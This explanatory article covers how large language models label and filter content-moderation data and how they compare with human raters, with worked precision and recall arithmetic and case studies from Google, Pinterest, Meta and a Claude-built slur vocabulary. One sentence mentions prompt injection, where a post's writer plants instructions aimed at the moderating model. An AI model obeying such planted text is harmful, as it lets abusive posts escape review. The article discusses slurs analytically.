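# Large language models as filters and annotators of content-moderation data, and how to check them against human raters

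## What moderation labels are and who makes them

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post on an online service against the law and the service's own rules, and acting on the result. The best-known action is removing a post, but *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) points out that the European Union's Digital Services Act also covers demoting a post so that fewer people see it, cutting off its revenue, and suspending the account behind it. Each of these actions is based on a label, a recorded judgment that a post is, for example, hate speech, or that it breaks no rule. People used to make most of these judgments, with some help from simpler software. Since 2023, large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made a growing share of them. Anyone who relies on these labels needs to know how often a careful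 person would have chosen a different one.

### Policies and their categories

Moderation labels are based on a policy. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a paper from Google, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) define a policy as any set of natural-language rules a platform uses to decide whether to prohibit content for safety reasons. Common categories are hate speech, harassment, adult content and scams, and many platforms add violent extremism, self-harm or election misinformation. The categories vary with the purpose. For example, the free classifier OpenAI described in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) covered sexual, hateful and violent text and the promotion of self-harm, but not scams.

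"Hate speech" has no single definition. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a *Hateful Conduct* policy that prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, which are race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. The definition excludes attacks on concepts and institutions, so a rater has to distinguish an insult to believers from an insult to their religion. The United Nations uses a broader definition, which covers any pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of who they are. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) adopts the UN wording and counts occupation, political affiliation and physical appearance among the protected characteristics. A slur against members of a trade can therefore be labeled hate speech in that paper's data even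 though it falls outside Meta's definition.

The right label can also depend on facts that are not in the text. Under Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* rules, minors who are not public figures get the most protection, so the target's age can change the label for the same insult. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules forbid slurs in advertisements even in contexts where an ordinary post may contain them. Besides keeping or removing content, Meta's *Facebook Community Standards* have categories for content that needs more context before anyone can judge it, content that may stay up behind a warning screen, and content for adults only.

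### What platforms and researchers do with labels

The most direct use of a label is to decide what happens to a post when a user reports it or its writer appeals against a removal. But most posts never reach a person, so platforms also use labelled examples to train classifiers, which are smaller and cheaper programs that score new posts. When a new piece of coded slang appears, the classifier misses it until somebody labels examples of it. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) call this the "cold start" problem in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*.

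Labelling also produces word lists. Annotators label individual terms, deciding whether each belongs on a list that software will later match against posts. A mistake on the list affects every post that contains the term.

Labels also let a platform estimate how much harm is present. Counting user reports gives a poor estimate, because many people do not report what they see and some went looking for it. Platforms instead draw a sample and label it to find the prevalence, which is the share of all items that are violations. The item may be a post or a single view of a post, and the choice matters a good deal. Facebook (2019) samples views, so that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*,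 write the measure that Pinterest uses as

prevalence = Σ (Cⱼ × Yⱼ) / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that post j received that day and Yⱼ is 1 if the post violates the policy and 0 if it does not. Take ten posts, nine of them harmless with 100 views each and one violation with 1,100 views. One post in ten is a violation, but 1,100 of the 2,000 views, or 55%, went to it.

### What human review costs

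Human review is slow and, at the scale of a large platform, expensive. Thomas and colleagues cite a commercial labelling service that charged $0.08 per item, which they put at roughly a hundred times the cost of using a language model at the time. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, labelling with a model, under instructions that specialists had reviewed, cut the time about fifteenfold and the cost more than tenfold. These savings made it affordable to measure prevalence daily, whereas earlier studies relied on human review and ran infrequently.

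The work also hurts some moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often make decisions in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. It surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company and found almost a quarter in moderate to severe psychological distress. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and about two thirds had handled images or accounts of child abuse. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

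Many more people can pass the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire than clinicians would diagnose with the disorder. Gauthier and colleagues also studied 19 moderators in the United States. Five passed the questionnaire cut-off, but clinical interviewers diagnosed PTSD in one. The interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as much more severe than those of 26 technical-support workers and data labellers who did not expect to see disturbing content. This comparison is better evidence of harm than the headline percentages.

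How much automation would relieve moderators is less clear. Spence and DeMarco found more distress among moderators who saw disturbing content daily than among those who saw it less often. But Gauthier and colleagues, who studied a larger sample, found that daily hours of exposure did not predict the severity of PTSD or depression after controlling for other features of the job, while a poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression. If the second result is right, sending moderators fewer posts without changing anything else about the job may help them less than platforms hope.

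### Scoring a model against people

To test whether a model can do the work, researchers compare its answers with a reference label, usually the majority vote of several human raters. Liartis and colleagues had three people mark each text as hate speech, not hate speech or unsure. They kept the majority label and discarded texts on which all three gave different answers. According to *Precision*, Meta's page on how it checks its own enforcement, the company may have two people review an item and bring in a third if the first two disagree.

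Suppose that human raters and a model go through the same 1,000 posts, with these invented counts:

| | Human raters: violation | Human raters: no violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags the post | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that human raters also count as violations, which is 80 out of 125, or 64%. When precision is low, harmless posts come down. Recall is the share of the violations identified by human raters that the model flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Low recall means harmful posts stay up.

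Precision is easier to estimate than recall. To estimate precision, a platform can ask people to review a sample of the posts it has removed, as Meta does. To estimate recall, people must search for violations among the posts the model did not flag. In the table, only 20 of those 875 posts are violations, and on a real platform violations would usually be even rarer.

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are violations. The model in the table catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts (45 of 900). If only 100 of 10,000 posts were violations, the same rates would produce 80 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 64% to about 14%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to precision on a live feed with few.

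All of these figures are based on the assumption that the human raters are right. Thomas and colleagues make this assumption openly, calling their raters' labels ground truth while granting that some may be wrong. A model therefore scores lower when it correctly labels an item that most raters got wrong.

### From crowd workers to language models

According to *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, a platform's existing employees at first moderated it alongside their other duties, and moderation became a specialised department as the volume of posts grew. Software helped from early on, first with word lists and simple statistical models and later with neural networks, but all of it still needed people to label examples. Researchers typically trained a few assistants to label a small set carefully and, when they needed more labels, paid crowd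 workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to provide them.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that the model labelled text more accurately than crowd workers. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles and gave ChatGPT the same written instructions as their research assistants and the crowd workers. The model received no labelled examples, a set-up known as zero-shot. Its accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', and each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price.

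The result drew wide attention in discussions of moderation, but it did not test moderation tasks such as finding hate speech. Many of the texts were about content moderation, and the questions were whether a tweet was relevant to that subject, what topic it dealt with, or where its writer stood on Section 230, a US law central to the debate. Annotators were told to mark a tweet as irrelevant if it was merely an example of moderated content. ChatGPT's accuracy on the relevant-or-irrelevant questions ranged from 59% to 83%, and Gilardi and colleagues scored it only on texts where two trained assistants had agreed, which probably left out many of the hard ones. They also reported that ChatGPT agreed with itself 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for pairs of trained assistants. That compares two runs of one model with two different people, and a model can repeat the same mistake consistently.

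Turkopticon, a group that organises Mechanical Turk workers, replied within weeks with *Beware the Hype* (2023), which disputed that ChatGPT had replaced human annotators. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) collects several cautions from researchers. Reiss warned that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers in zero-shot use. Another team concluded that success depends heavily on the data and the task, so each new task needs its own check against labels from human experts.

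In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* proposed using GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to label content and improve moderation policies. Policy experts write a rule and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choices, then clarify any ambiguity in the rule. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the results, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller model to do most of the moderation. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. Under this procedure, a disagreement may mean that the policy is poorly worded as well as that the model is wrong, an idea that has lasted. The evidence on accuracy was thin, since OpenAI published no details of its experiments. According to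 Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI told reporters that the method did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

An early outside test found weaker results, though it used an older and cheaper model. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 communities on the discussion site Reddit and asked it to judge 1,000 comments from each, half of which the community's moderators had removed. In the median community, precision was 83% and recall 40%. The model was usually right when it flagged a comment, but it missed about three in five of the comments moderators had removed. The even split also makes precision look higher than it would be in an ordinary discussion, where far fewer than half of comments are removed.

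Models have improved greatly since then, and platforms are already using them while the argument continues. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. In November, Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, described a similar shift at TikTok. Kath and colleagues now find language models at every stage of the process, from producing training labels to helping with appeals and auditing past decisions for bias.

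### Filtering, labelling and describing

A model can take over three jobs in that process. As a filter, it decides whether to keep or remove each item. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hate terms across time, used a model prompted to act as a computational linguist and return only the candidate words that are hateful or offensive in current use. As an annotator, a model labels each item, for example with the policy a post breaks or the group a slur targets. As a writer, it describes what a term means and when it is offensive, or explains why a post broke the rules.

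Labeling, filtering and writing descriptions go wrong in different ways. A wrong label stays in the data, where a later reader can find it. An item that a filter wrongly discards goes unnoticed unless someone checks the discards. A description has no single correct answer to compare it with, so people have to grade it, and a fluent paragraph can be wrong in one detail. Liartis and colleagues used one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, for all three jobs when they built English and French vocabularies of derogatory terms from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Two legal experts then reviewed a tenth of the entries and found the results satisfactory in over 90% of cases. That figure covers the filtering, labels and descriptions together.

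## How Claude filtered and described a vocabulary of derogatory terms

The vocabularies that Liartis and colleagues built with Claude are one half of a system that finds hate speech and explains it to users. Software searches a post for any term in the vocabulary. When it finds one, a language model reads the post alongside the vocabulary's description of the term, decides whether the writer used it hatefully, and writes a short explanation. The model is instructed to reuse the description's wording in that explanation. A mistake in an entry can therefore change the verdict on a post, and the explanation the user reads may repeat it.

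Each entry has four parts: the term, a description of its meanings (including inoffensive ones), the group characteristics it targets, and a link to the dictionary page it came from. The team made vocabularies for English, French and Greek. It wanted only terms that are derogatory towards a group by their own meaning. It gave "asshole" as an example of a word to leave out, because the word is rude but does not demean any particular group.

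### Collecting candidates from Wiktionary

The team chose Wiktionary, a free dictionary written by volunteers, mainly because no open alternative was large enough, especially in Greek. Its editors also mark words with usage labels such as "derogatory", and a program can retrieve every word with a given label. The team collected derogatory terms, offensive terms and vulgarities in English, pejorative terms and insults in French, and words from a longer set of categories and tags for derogatory, insulting and vulgar words in Greek. This produced 11,310 English, 3,749 French and 965 Greek candidates.

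The lists miss any slur that no volunteer has labelled, and no later step can recover it. They also include many crude words that don't target a group, so they need a filter.

The team then used a program to extract each term's definitions from Wiktionary. Wiktionary pages have no consistent marker for definitions, so the program looked for headings that name a part of speech, such as "Noun", and took the list of definitions under each one. It discarded other sections, such as the pronunciation guide, and joined all the definitions of a term into a single numbered list. Claude received only the term and this list.

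### The prompt

The paper presents filtering, categorising and describing as separate steps, but the published prompt has Claude Sonnet 3.7 do all three in one answer. It casts Claude as an expert in English and its slang, warns that some of the terms are not hate speech, and sets these tasks:

1. Decide whether the term can constitute hate speech. The prompt's definition closely follows the United Nations one and names twelve identity characteristics, among them gender, race, religion, occupation and physical appearance. A word that merely insults an individual does not qualify. A word with innocent meanings still qualifies if another of its meanings demeans a group. Claude has to base this judgment on the definitions supplied.
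2. If the term qualifies, choose one or more of the twelve characteristics as its categories.
3. If the term qualifies, write an entry that explains when it is offensive, when it is acceptable, how it acquired its derogatory meaning, and any relevant background.

Claude returns four machine-readable fields: brief reasoning, a true-or-false verdict, the categories and the entry. The last two are empty for a rejected term.

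The prompt also contains three worked examples, so the labelling is few-shot. "Welfare queen" is kept, under race and socioeconomic status. "Nerd" is excluded because it may be used to tease people but does not target an identity group. "Slut" is kept, although its twelve definitions include a maidservant and a rag soaked in something flammable.

Two of these examples are debatable. One definition supplied for "nerd" is a person who is socially inept or unattractive, and physical appearance is among the twelve characteristics, so a strict reader could have kept the word. "Slut" is categorized under sexual orientation as well as gender, even though its definitions are about promiscuity, so Claude could reasonably infer that any insult about sexual behaviour belongs under sexual orientation. The team adjusted its prompts after checking small samples by hand, but did not have the budget to compare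 different wordings systematically.

### Who did what, and what the reviewers found

Greek had few enough candidate terms for people to filter and categorise them by hand, with help from native speakers. English and French had too many, so Claude filtered and categorised those. Claude wrote the descriptions in all three languages.

| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 11,310 | 3,749 | 965 |
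| Filtered and categorised by | Claude | Claude | People |
| Described by | Claude | Claude | Claude |
| Share of entries reviewed by experts | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Final entries | 3,904 | 1,644 | 288 |
| Share of candidates kept | 35% | 44% | 30% |

People kept a smaller share of the Greek candidates than Claude kept of the English or French ones. The starting lists differ too much to tell whether this is because Claude is more lenient. For instance, the French list did not draw on a category of vulgarities, so it probably had less general swearing to remove.

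In English and French, where Claude assigned the category labels, the average entry has about 1.5 and 1.4 labels respectively, compared with 1.2 in Greek. The most common English labels are ethnicity (1,194 entries) and gender (1,109). About a fifth of the English entries are labeled with political affiliation, which Meta's policy does not protect.

The published labels also do not match the published prompt. The prompt offers a label for occupation, but no entry in any of the vocabularies has it. Across the three languages, 422 entries have the label "public institutions" and 41 have "other", but the prompt offers neither. Liartis and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have renamed or reassigned labels afterwards, or printed a different version of the prompt from the one they ran.

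The two legal experts reviewed the results and corrected them where necessary. Both have a Master of Laws degree and work on matters such as online abuse and anti-discrimination law. They checked the whole Greek vocabulary and a tenth of the English and French ones, or about 390 English and 164 French entries. They found the results satisfactory in over 90% of cases, and most of the rest needed minor corrections but weren't wrong. An appendix gives a slightly different account, in which the evaluators agreed with over 90% of Claude's filtering and found the descriptions good enough. If the English and French samples were drawn from the finished vocabulary, they contained none of the roughly 9,500 terms that Claude had discarded in those languages.

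It may no longer be possible to repeat the study exactly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own platforms on February 19, 2026, five months before Liartis and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings. They had used the model through Amazon Web Services, and Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on its Bedrock service.

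### One term, from dictionary to description

The paper's sample entry is for "bitch". Wiktionary currently lists 19 English senses of the word, 16 for the noun and three for the verb, though the version the team collected may have differed slightly. The senses include a female dog, a promiscuous woman, a disagreeable person (usually a woman), a weak or effeminate man, an obviously gay man and, humorously, a friend. Others have nothing to do with a person's identity, such as a complaint, a difficult problem, a queen in cards or chess and, in obsolete university slang, tea.

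The finished description, a single paragraph, says the word is mainly offensive when people use it about women, to imply that they are aggressive, unpleasant or too assertive, and that it suggests weakness or effeminacy when used about men. It also mentions the neutral sense of a female dog and the affectionate use among some LGBTQ+ communities and close friends, which is generally inappropriate for outsiders. The categories are gender and sexual orientation.

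The description omits most of the 19 senses, although the team had specified that it should cover all of them. This could matter when the system checks a post, because the model first works out which meaning the writer intended. For example, a student might complain that an exam question was a bitch, but the only neutral meaning in the description is the dog. The model may well recognise the idiom anyway, but without help from the vocabulary. The sense that refers to gay men is also missing, so the description does not explain why the entry has the label for sexual orientation.

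The description also includes the claims that people often admire the same traits in men and that the word's history reflects attitudes that devalue women. Neither is in the dictionary's definitions. The remark about LGBTQ+ communities isn't either, although the humorous sense of "friend" comes close to it. All three claims are plausible, but either Claude supplied them from its training or a reviewer added them. The team chose this entry as its sample, so it is probably at least as good as the average entry.

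### Working from the dictionary

Liartis and colleagues gave Claude dictionary text because a model may not recognise rare or recent expressions. Without it, a model could miss the offensive sense of such a term or invent one. Readers can also follow the link to Wiktionary to check the entry against the definition.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) gives some indirect support to this choice. It tested how well models define queer slang, using 1,024 English sentences paired with slang terms and reference definitions. The models did worse than people, but they improved when the prompt included information about the slang and when it included a sentence using the term. In the hand-checked answers, adding the sentence eliminated completely wrong definitions, though some still lacked cultural nuance. The support is indirect because this test supplied sentences and background, whereas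 Claude had dictionary definitions and, judging by the worked examples, no sentences using the terms.

The design still relies heavily on Claude's memory. The prompt has Claude explain how a term became derogatory, but the program apparently discarded the sections on word origins and everything else outside the definitions. In the "welfare queen" example given to Claude, the single definition supplied describes a woman who collects welfare out of laziness rather than need, and the model answer adds Ronald Reagan's 1976 presidential campaign and a racial stereotype about Black women. Claude is therefore supposed to judge the term from the dictionary but explain it partly from memory, and the finished entry does not mark which statements came from which source.

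Claude could see the word itself, so even its judgment was not based purely on the dictionary. *HALTT* hid the word at one stage of its filtering so that the model had to judge the definitions alone.

### Doing everything in one call

Claude had about 15,000 English and French candidate terms to judge. Asking for the verdict, categories and description in a single call avoided sending the definitions of every accepted term again for each further task.

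The drawback is that an early error carries through to the rest of the answer. A language model writes its answer in order, and each new word depends on the ones before it. In the format the team chose, the reasoning comes first, then the verdict, the categories and the entry. If Claude misreads a definition and decides that a harmless term demeans a group, it then has to name the group and explain the offence, producing a fluent case for including a word that does not belong. The categories and the entry will agree with the verdict, but this agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because all three rest on the same misreading.

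When Claude wrongly rejects a term, the only explanation left is in the reasoning field, which a reviewer could read when checking the discards.

In Greek, people decided which terms to keep and assigned their categories, so a misreading by Claude could spoil a term's description but not affect whether the term was kept. A team with more money could get some of the same protection in English by having people correct Claude's decisions about which terms to keep before it writes any descriptions.

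Liartis and colleagues did not measure whether combining the tasks made Claude less accurate. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) describes a way to test this. Its prompts had models label tweets on 4, 10 or 25 variables at once. To separate the effect of extra tasks from the effect of a longer prompt, a control prompt had only four variables but was padded with background reading to the length of the longest prompt. A test on the vocabulary would also need a version with separate calls, because later answers in that work depend on earlier ones.

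### Reclaimed terms

Liartis and colleagues report that Claude's descriptions often treat a slur as derogatory even when members of the group it targets have reclaimed it and use it among themselves without hostility. Their example is "tranny", which some trans people have reclaimed. They attribute the error to Wiktionary, which does not always reflect recent changes in how particular communities use a word.

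The dictionary may not be the only cause. According to a usage note in a May 2024 copy of Wiktionary's *tranny* entry, trans people occasionally apply the word to themselves as a reclaimed slur. The note appears below the definitions, which are all the team's program kept. The website Kaikki, which republishes Wiktionary's content as structured data, lists seven senses in *"tranny" meaning in English*, and none of them covers reclaimed use. The program therefore quite likely removed this information before Claude saw the entry. If so, keeping the usage notes would be an easy improvement.

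The fault is also uneven. The descriptions of "bitch" and "slut" both mention reclaimed use, even though the definitions supplied for "slut" do not. The "slut" description is one of the worked examples, so Claude had at least one example of how to cover reclaimed use. For a less familiar slur, it may have had no usage note and little training data to draw on.

The team corrected the affected descriptions where it could. It also instructed the model that checks posts to treat a term as much less hateful, or not hateful, when members of the targeted group use it in a reclaimed way. But the model also receives the vocabulary's description and has to reuse its phrasing. If a description hasn't been corrected, the general instruction to allow for reclaimed use conflicts with specific wording that classes that use as derogatory.

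## Labelling posts from a written policy, and the review queues built on it

For the vocabularies, Claude judged single terms against one definition of hate speech. A platform has to judge whole posts, often against dozens of rules, and then act on the results. To use a language model for this, the platform has to turn its policy into a prompt and decide which posts the model can handle without human review.

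### Turning a policy into a prompt

Thomas and colleagues rewrote each of Google's public policies as a numbered list of clauses. The misinformation policy became eight clauses, one of which covers false claims of widespread fraud in certain past national elections. They prompted the model to act as an expert moderator and answer in one word, yes or no, whether a comment violates the policy.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) wrote a fuller prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The prompt defines hate speech, lists five common forms of it (including threats, dehumanisation and subtle negativity towards a group), and excludes posts that are merely offensive, political or profane. The model returns 1 for hate and 0 for everything else.

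Any gap between the prompt and the human raters' instructions is counted as model error. The GPT-5.1 prompt includes age, disability and serious disease among its protected characteristics, and it counts implicit negativity as hate. The raters' instructions, as summarised by Tonneau and colleagues, list race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation, and require a direct attack or the promotion of violence. If GPT-5.1 followed its definition closely, which is far from certain, it would have flagged some posts that were not hate under the raters' instructions.

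A prompt can also include labelled examples. Thomas and colleagues used five: three violations and two harmless comments. With the stronger of their two models, hand-picked examples changed accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point. It usually worked better to select, for each comment, the most similar examples from a store of comments that people had already labelled. This raised accuracy on harassment from 86.2% to 90.1%. It could also help with new slang, because staff can add a labelled example without retraining the model. But the method depends on correct labels. When the team reversed the label on one of the five examples, accuracy on election misinformation fell to 94.0%, compared with 98.7% for the hand-picked set.

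Long prompts also reduce accuracy. Thomas and colleagues put four policies, 40 clauses in all, into a single prompt, and accuracy on hate speech fell from 90.1% to 87.5%. Accuracy on election misinformation, the last policy in the prompt, fell most, from 98.3% to 84.6%. They estimate that the combined prompt would cost about $762 for 50,000 comments, a third less than the $1,137 for separate prompts with examples.

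The prompt also contains the post itself, and the post's writer may want to fool the model. They can include instructions addressed to the model, known as prompt injection, or hide a violation in harmless text. Thomas and colleagues found that accuracy declined on longer comments, but they did not test deliberate attacks.

### A yes-or-no answer or a score

A yes-or-no answer gives the platform one fixed balance between precision and recall. Using the same prompt, Thomas and colleagues scored each comment by the probability that the model assigned to "Yes" as its next word, and flagged every comment that scored above a cut-off. A comment with a score of 0.3 is flagged at a cut-off of 0.2 but not at 0.5. Lowering the cut-off catches more violations but also wrongly flags more harmless comments.

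The same prompt can then serve different purposes if the cut-off is changed. A team that wants to discard harmless posts sets a low cut-off so that it misses few violations, while a team that removes posts automatically sets a high one. Tonneau and colleagues collected only a 1 or a 0 from GPT-5.1, so their results for that model cover a single trade-off between missed violations and wrongly flagged posts, and do not show how well it could rank posts.

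### Where the model can sit

Thomas and colleagues describe five ways to use a model in a review queue, and they simulated four of them. They used English comments that Google's trained raters had already judged. The set had 10,000 violations of each of four policies and 10,000 comments that broke none of them. Each simulated queue covered one policy, and half of its comments were violations. The model was text-unicorn, the larger of two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023 that is now several generations old.

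| Use of the model | What happens to a post | Result in the simulated queues |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding harmless posts | Posts with very low scores leave the queue; people review the rest | Discarded 54.5% to 98.2% of harmless comments while keeping about 99% of violations |
| Sending severe posts ahead | Posts with very high scores skip human review or go to the front | Caught 48.8% to 99.7% of violations at about 95% precision |
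| Deciding alone | The model's answer stands unless the user appeals | 90.1% to 98.2% accuracy |
| Catching human errors | A person and the model both label the post; more people review disagreements | Model and raters disagreed on 7.4% of comments |
| Assisting raters | The model highlights passages for the person deciding | Not simulated |

The ranges are wide because of differences between policies. Election misinformation was the easiest throughout. For hate speech and harassment, no cut-off reached 99% precision, so a platform that required this precision could not have let the model remove such comments by itself.

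Some of the model's apparent errors were probably mistakes by the raters. Researchers on the team relabelled 500 comments and thought that 8% of those the raters had passed as harmless might be violations. They could not judge another 15% without the surrounding conversation, which the raters had seen but the model had not. They also reviewed 400 disagreements between the model and the raters. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the raters in 43%. In one case, the model had flagged a comment containing "88", a Nazi code that the rater may have missed. On violent extremism, they sided with the raters in 50% of cases and with the model in 34%. These percentages are rough because the researchers were not trained in the policies, but the results support using a model to find decisions worth reviewing.

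Thomas and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were better suited to discarding, escalating and checking than to deciding alone. They added that if a platform does let a model decide alone, appeals should not go back to the same model.

Meta has used the discarding design since at least 2025. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, reported that the company was using language models to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that reviewers could spend their time on posts more likely to break them.

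### The live pilot at Google

Google then tried text-unicorn on a live queue of user reports, where human raters find no violation in about 90% of cases. The queue covers more than 20 policies, and the team put them all into one prompt to limit costs. The model did badly with long policies, so the team shortened the clauses and made them broader. For example, a rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people by race might become a rule against talking about a person's race at all. Such a rule would be absurd for removing posts, but here a flag only sent the post to a person for review.

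For 30 days the model labelled a random sample of 2,700 reported items without affecting any decisions, while people reviewed them as usual. At 95.1% recall, it could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue. The sample contained about 270 violations, so the model would have discarded about 13 of them along with about 1,100 harmless items. The share of violations in the queue would have risen from 10% to about 16%.

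This reduction is useful, but much smaller than in the simulation. At about the same recall, the model discarded at least 85% of the harmless comments in the simulated queues but only about 46% of the harmless items in the live queue. The crowded prompt and the broad clauses probably explain part of the difference.

In a separate trial, the model highlighted keywords in the text for raters who had opted in. Over two weeks and more than 500 items, their recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks, and their precision was 11 points higher. They took about as long as before. No group worked without highlights over the same two weeks, so some of the gain could be due to a different mix of posts or to raters taking extra care during a trial. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such help may bias raters towards the model's answer.

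### Sending uncertain cases to people

A score close to the cut-off is one sign that a post needs human review. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, look for another sign in the reasons a model gives. They run five copies of one model, each instructed to concentrate on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy votes to keep or remove the post and writes a justification. Software then measures how similar the five justifications are in meaning.

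If at least four copies vote the same way for similar reasons, the post is a candidate for an automatic decision. If the vote is more evenly split but the reasons are still similar, the copies probably understood the post the same way and weighed the considerations differently. Wawer and Chudziak argue that a person should decide these cases, because a better model would not settle a conflict of values.

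The test used 1,000 items from a hate speech collection that preserves every human rater's label. The task was to pick out the quarter of items on which the raters had disagreed most. The score was the chance that a random item from that quarter ranked above a random item from the rest, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for looking only at how evenly the votes split and 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence. A small classifier trained on 200 items with known human disagreement did about as well as the method, at 0.73.

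The improvement is modest, and it takes five model calls per post. Only 41 of the 1,000 items fell into the group with matching votes and similar reasons, so a platform that automated only that group would save little human work. The method also predicts where people disagree rather than where the model is wrong, so if all five copies misread a piece of slang in the same way, the post goes through without review.

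### Why rarity matters

Violations made up half of the comments in Google's simulated queues and about a tenth of the items in its live queue. The share is far lower among all the posts on a platform. Tonneau and colleagues found that on average 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

As the earlier example of 1,000 posts showed, precision falls as violations become rarer. The general formula is

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

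The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flags. Take a model with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, and give it a million posts from each of three places:

| Source of the posts | Prevalence | Posts flagged | Violations among them | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 95% |
| Queue of user reports | 10% | 140,000 | 95,000 | 68% |
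| All tweets | 0.29% | about 52,600 | about 2,750 | 5% |

In the last row, only 2,900 posts are violations, and the model finds nearly all of them. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the 997,100 harmless posts, or almost 50,000. If the platform removed every flagged post, about 19 of every 20 removals would be wrong. For precision to reach even 50% at the same recall, the model could wrongly flag at most about one harmless post in 360.

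The best hate speech prompt in Thomas and colleagues' study had 94.8% recall and a 12.7% false-positive rate, which gave 88.2% precision on their balanced test set. If 0.29% of posts were hate speech, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%. Precision in practice would probably be higher, because many of the harmless comments in their test came close to breaking a policy, and ordinary posts are easier to recognize as harmless.

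The same arithmetic makes it much safer to use the model to discard harmless posts than to remove harmful ones. In the last row of the table, the model leaves about 947,400 posts unflagged, and only 145 of them are violations. A platform could leave these posts up without review and have people check the other 52,600. It would still need reviewers, who would read about 19 posts for each violation.

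The volume of content adds to the problem. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), hundreds of billions of items were produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 100 million wrong flags for every hundred billion harmless items.

### A test on one day of Twitter

Most tests of hate speech detection use datasets in which hate speech is far more common than on a platform. Tonneau and colleagues instead started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, before Twitter changed owners and became X. They sampled 540,000 original tweets across eight languages and four countries where English dominates. For each language or country, they drew 30,000 at random and 15,000 favoring tweets that had attracted likes, replies and shares.

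Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following instructions written to match Twitter's policy. "Offensive" meant abuse or profanity that did not target a protected group. Each tweet received the majority label, and the lead author checked every tweet that any rater had marked as hateful. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

The eight random language samples contained 706 hateful tweets out of 240,000. Weighted by how much people tweet in each language, prevalence was 0.23%, or about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were no longer online, including any that users had deleted themselves. Scams and adult content were much more likely to disappear than comparable neutral tweets, but hateful tweets were barely more likely to.

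To see whether better software could have changed this, the team tested GPT-5.1 without examples, popular open-source classifiers trained on hate speech, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. None was reliable enough to act alone. The classifiers missed most of the hate at a high cut-off and flagged large amounts of harmless text at a low one. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision.

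Perspective was the best of the scoring systems in all eight languages. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, was 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.003, the prevalence of hateful tweets. The figures for single languages are imprecise, because the English sample had only 58 hateful tweets and the Portuguese one 32.

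The most common false alarms were offensive tweets, which used crude language but had no protected target. They made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Other false alarms quoted hate speech to report or criticise it, or needed context that the tweet did not contain.

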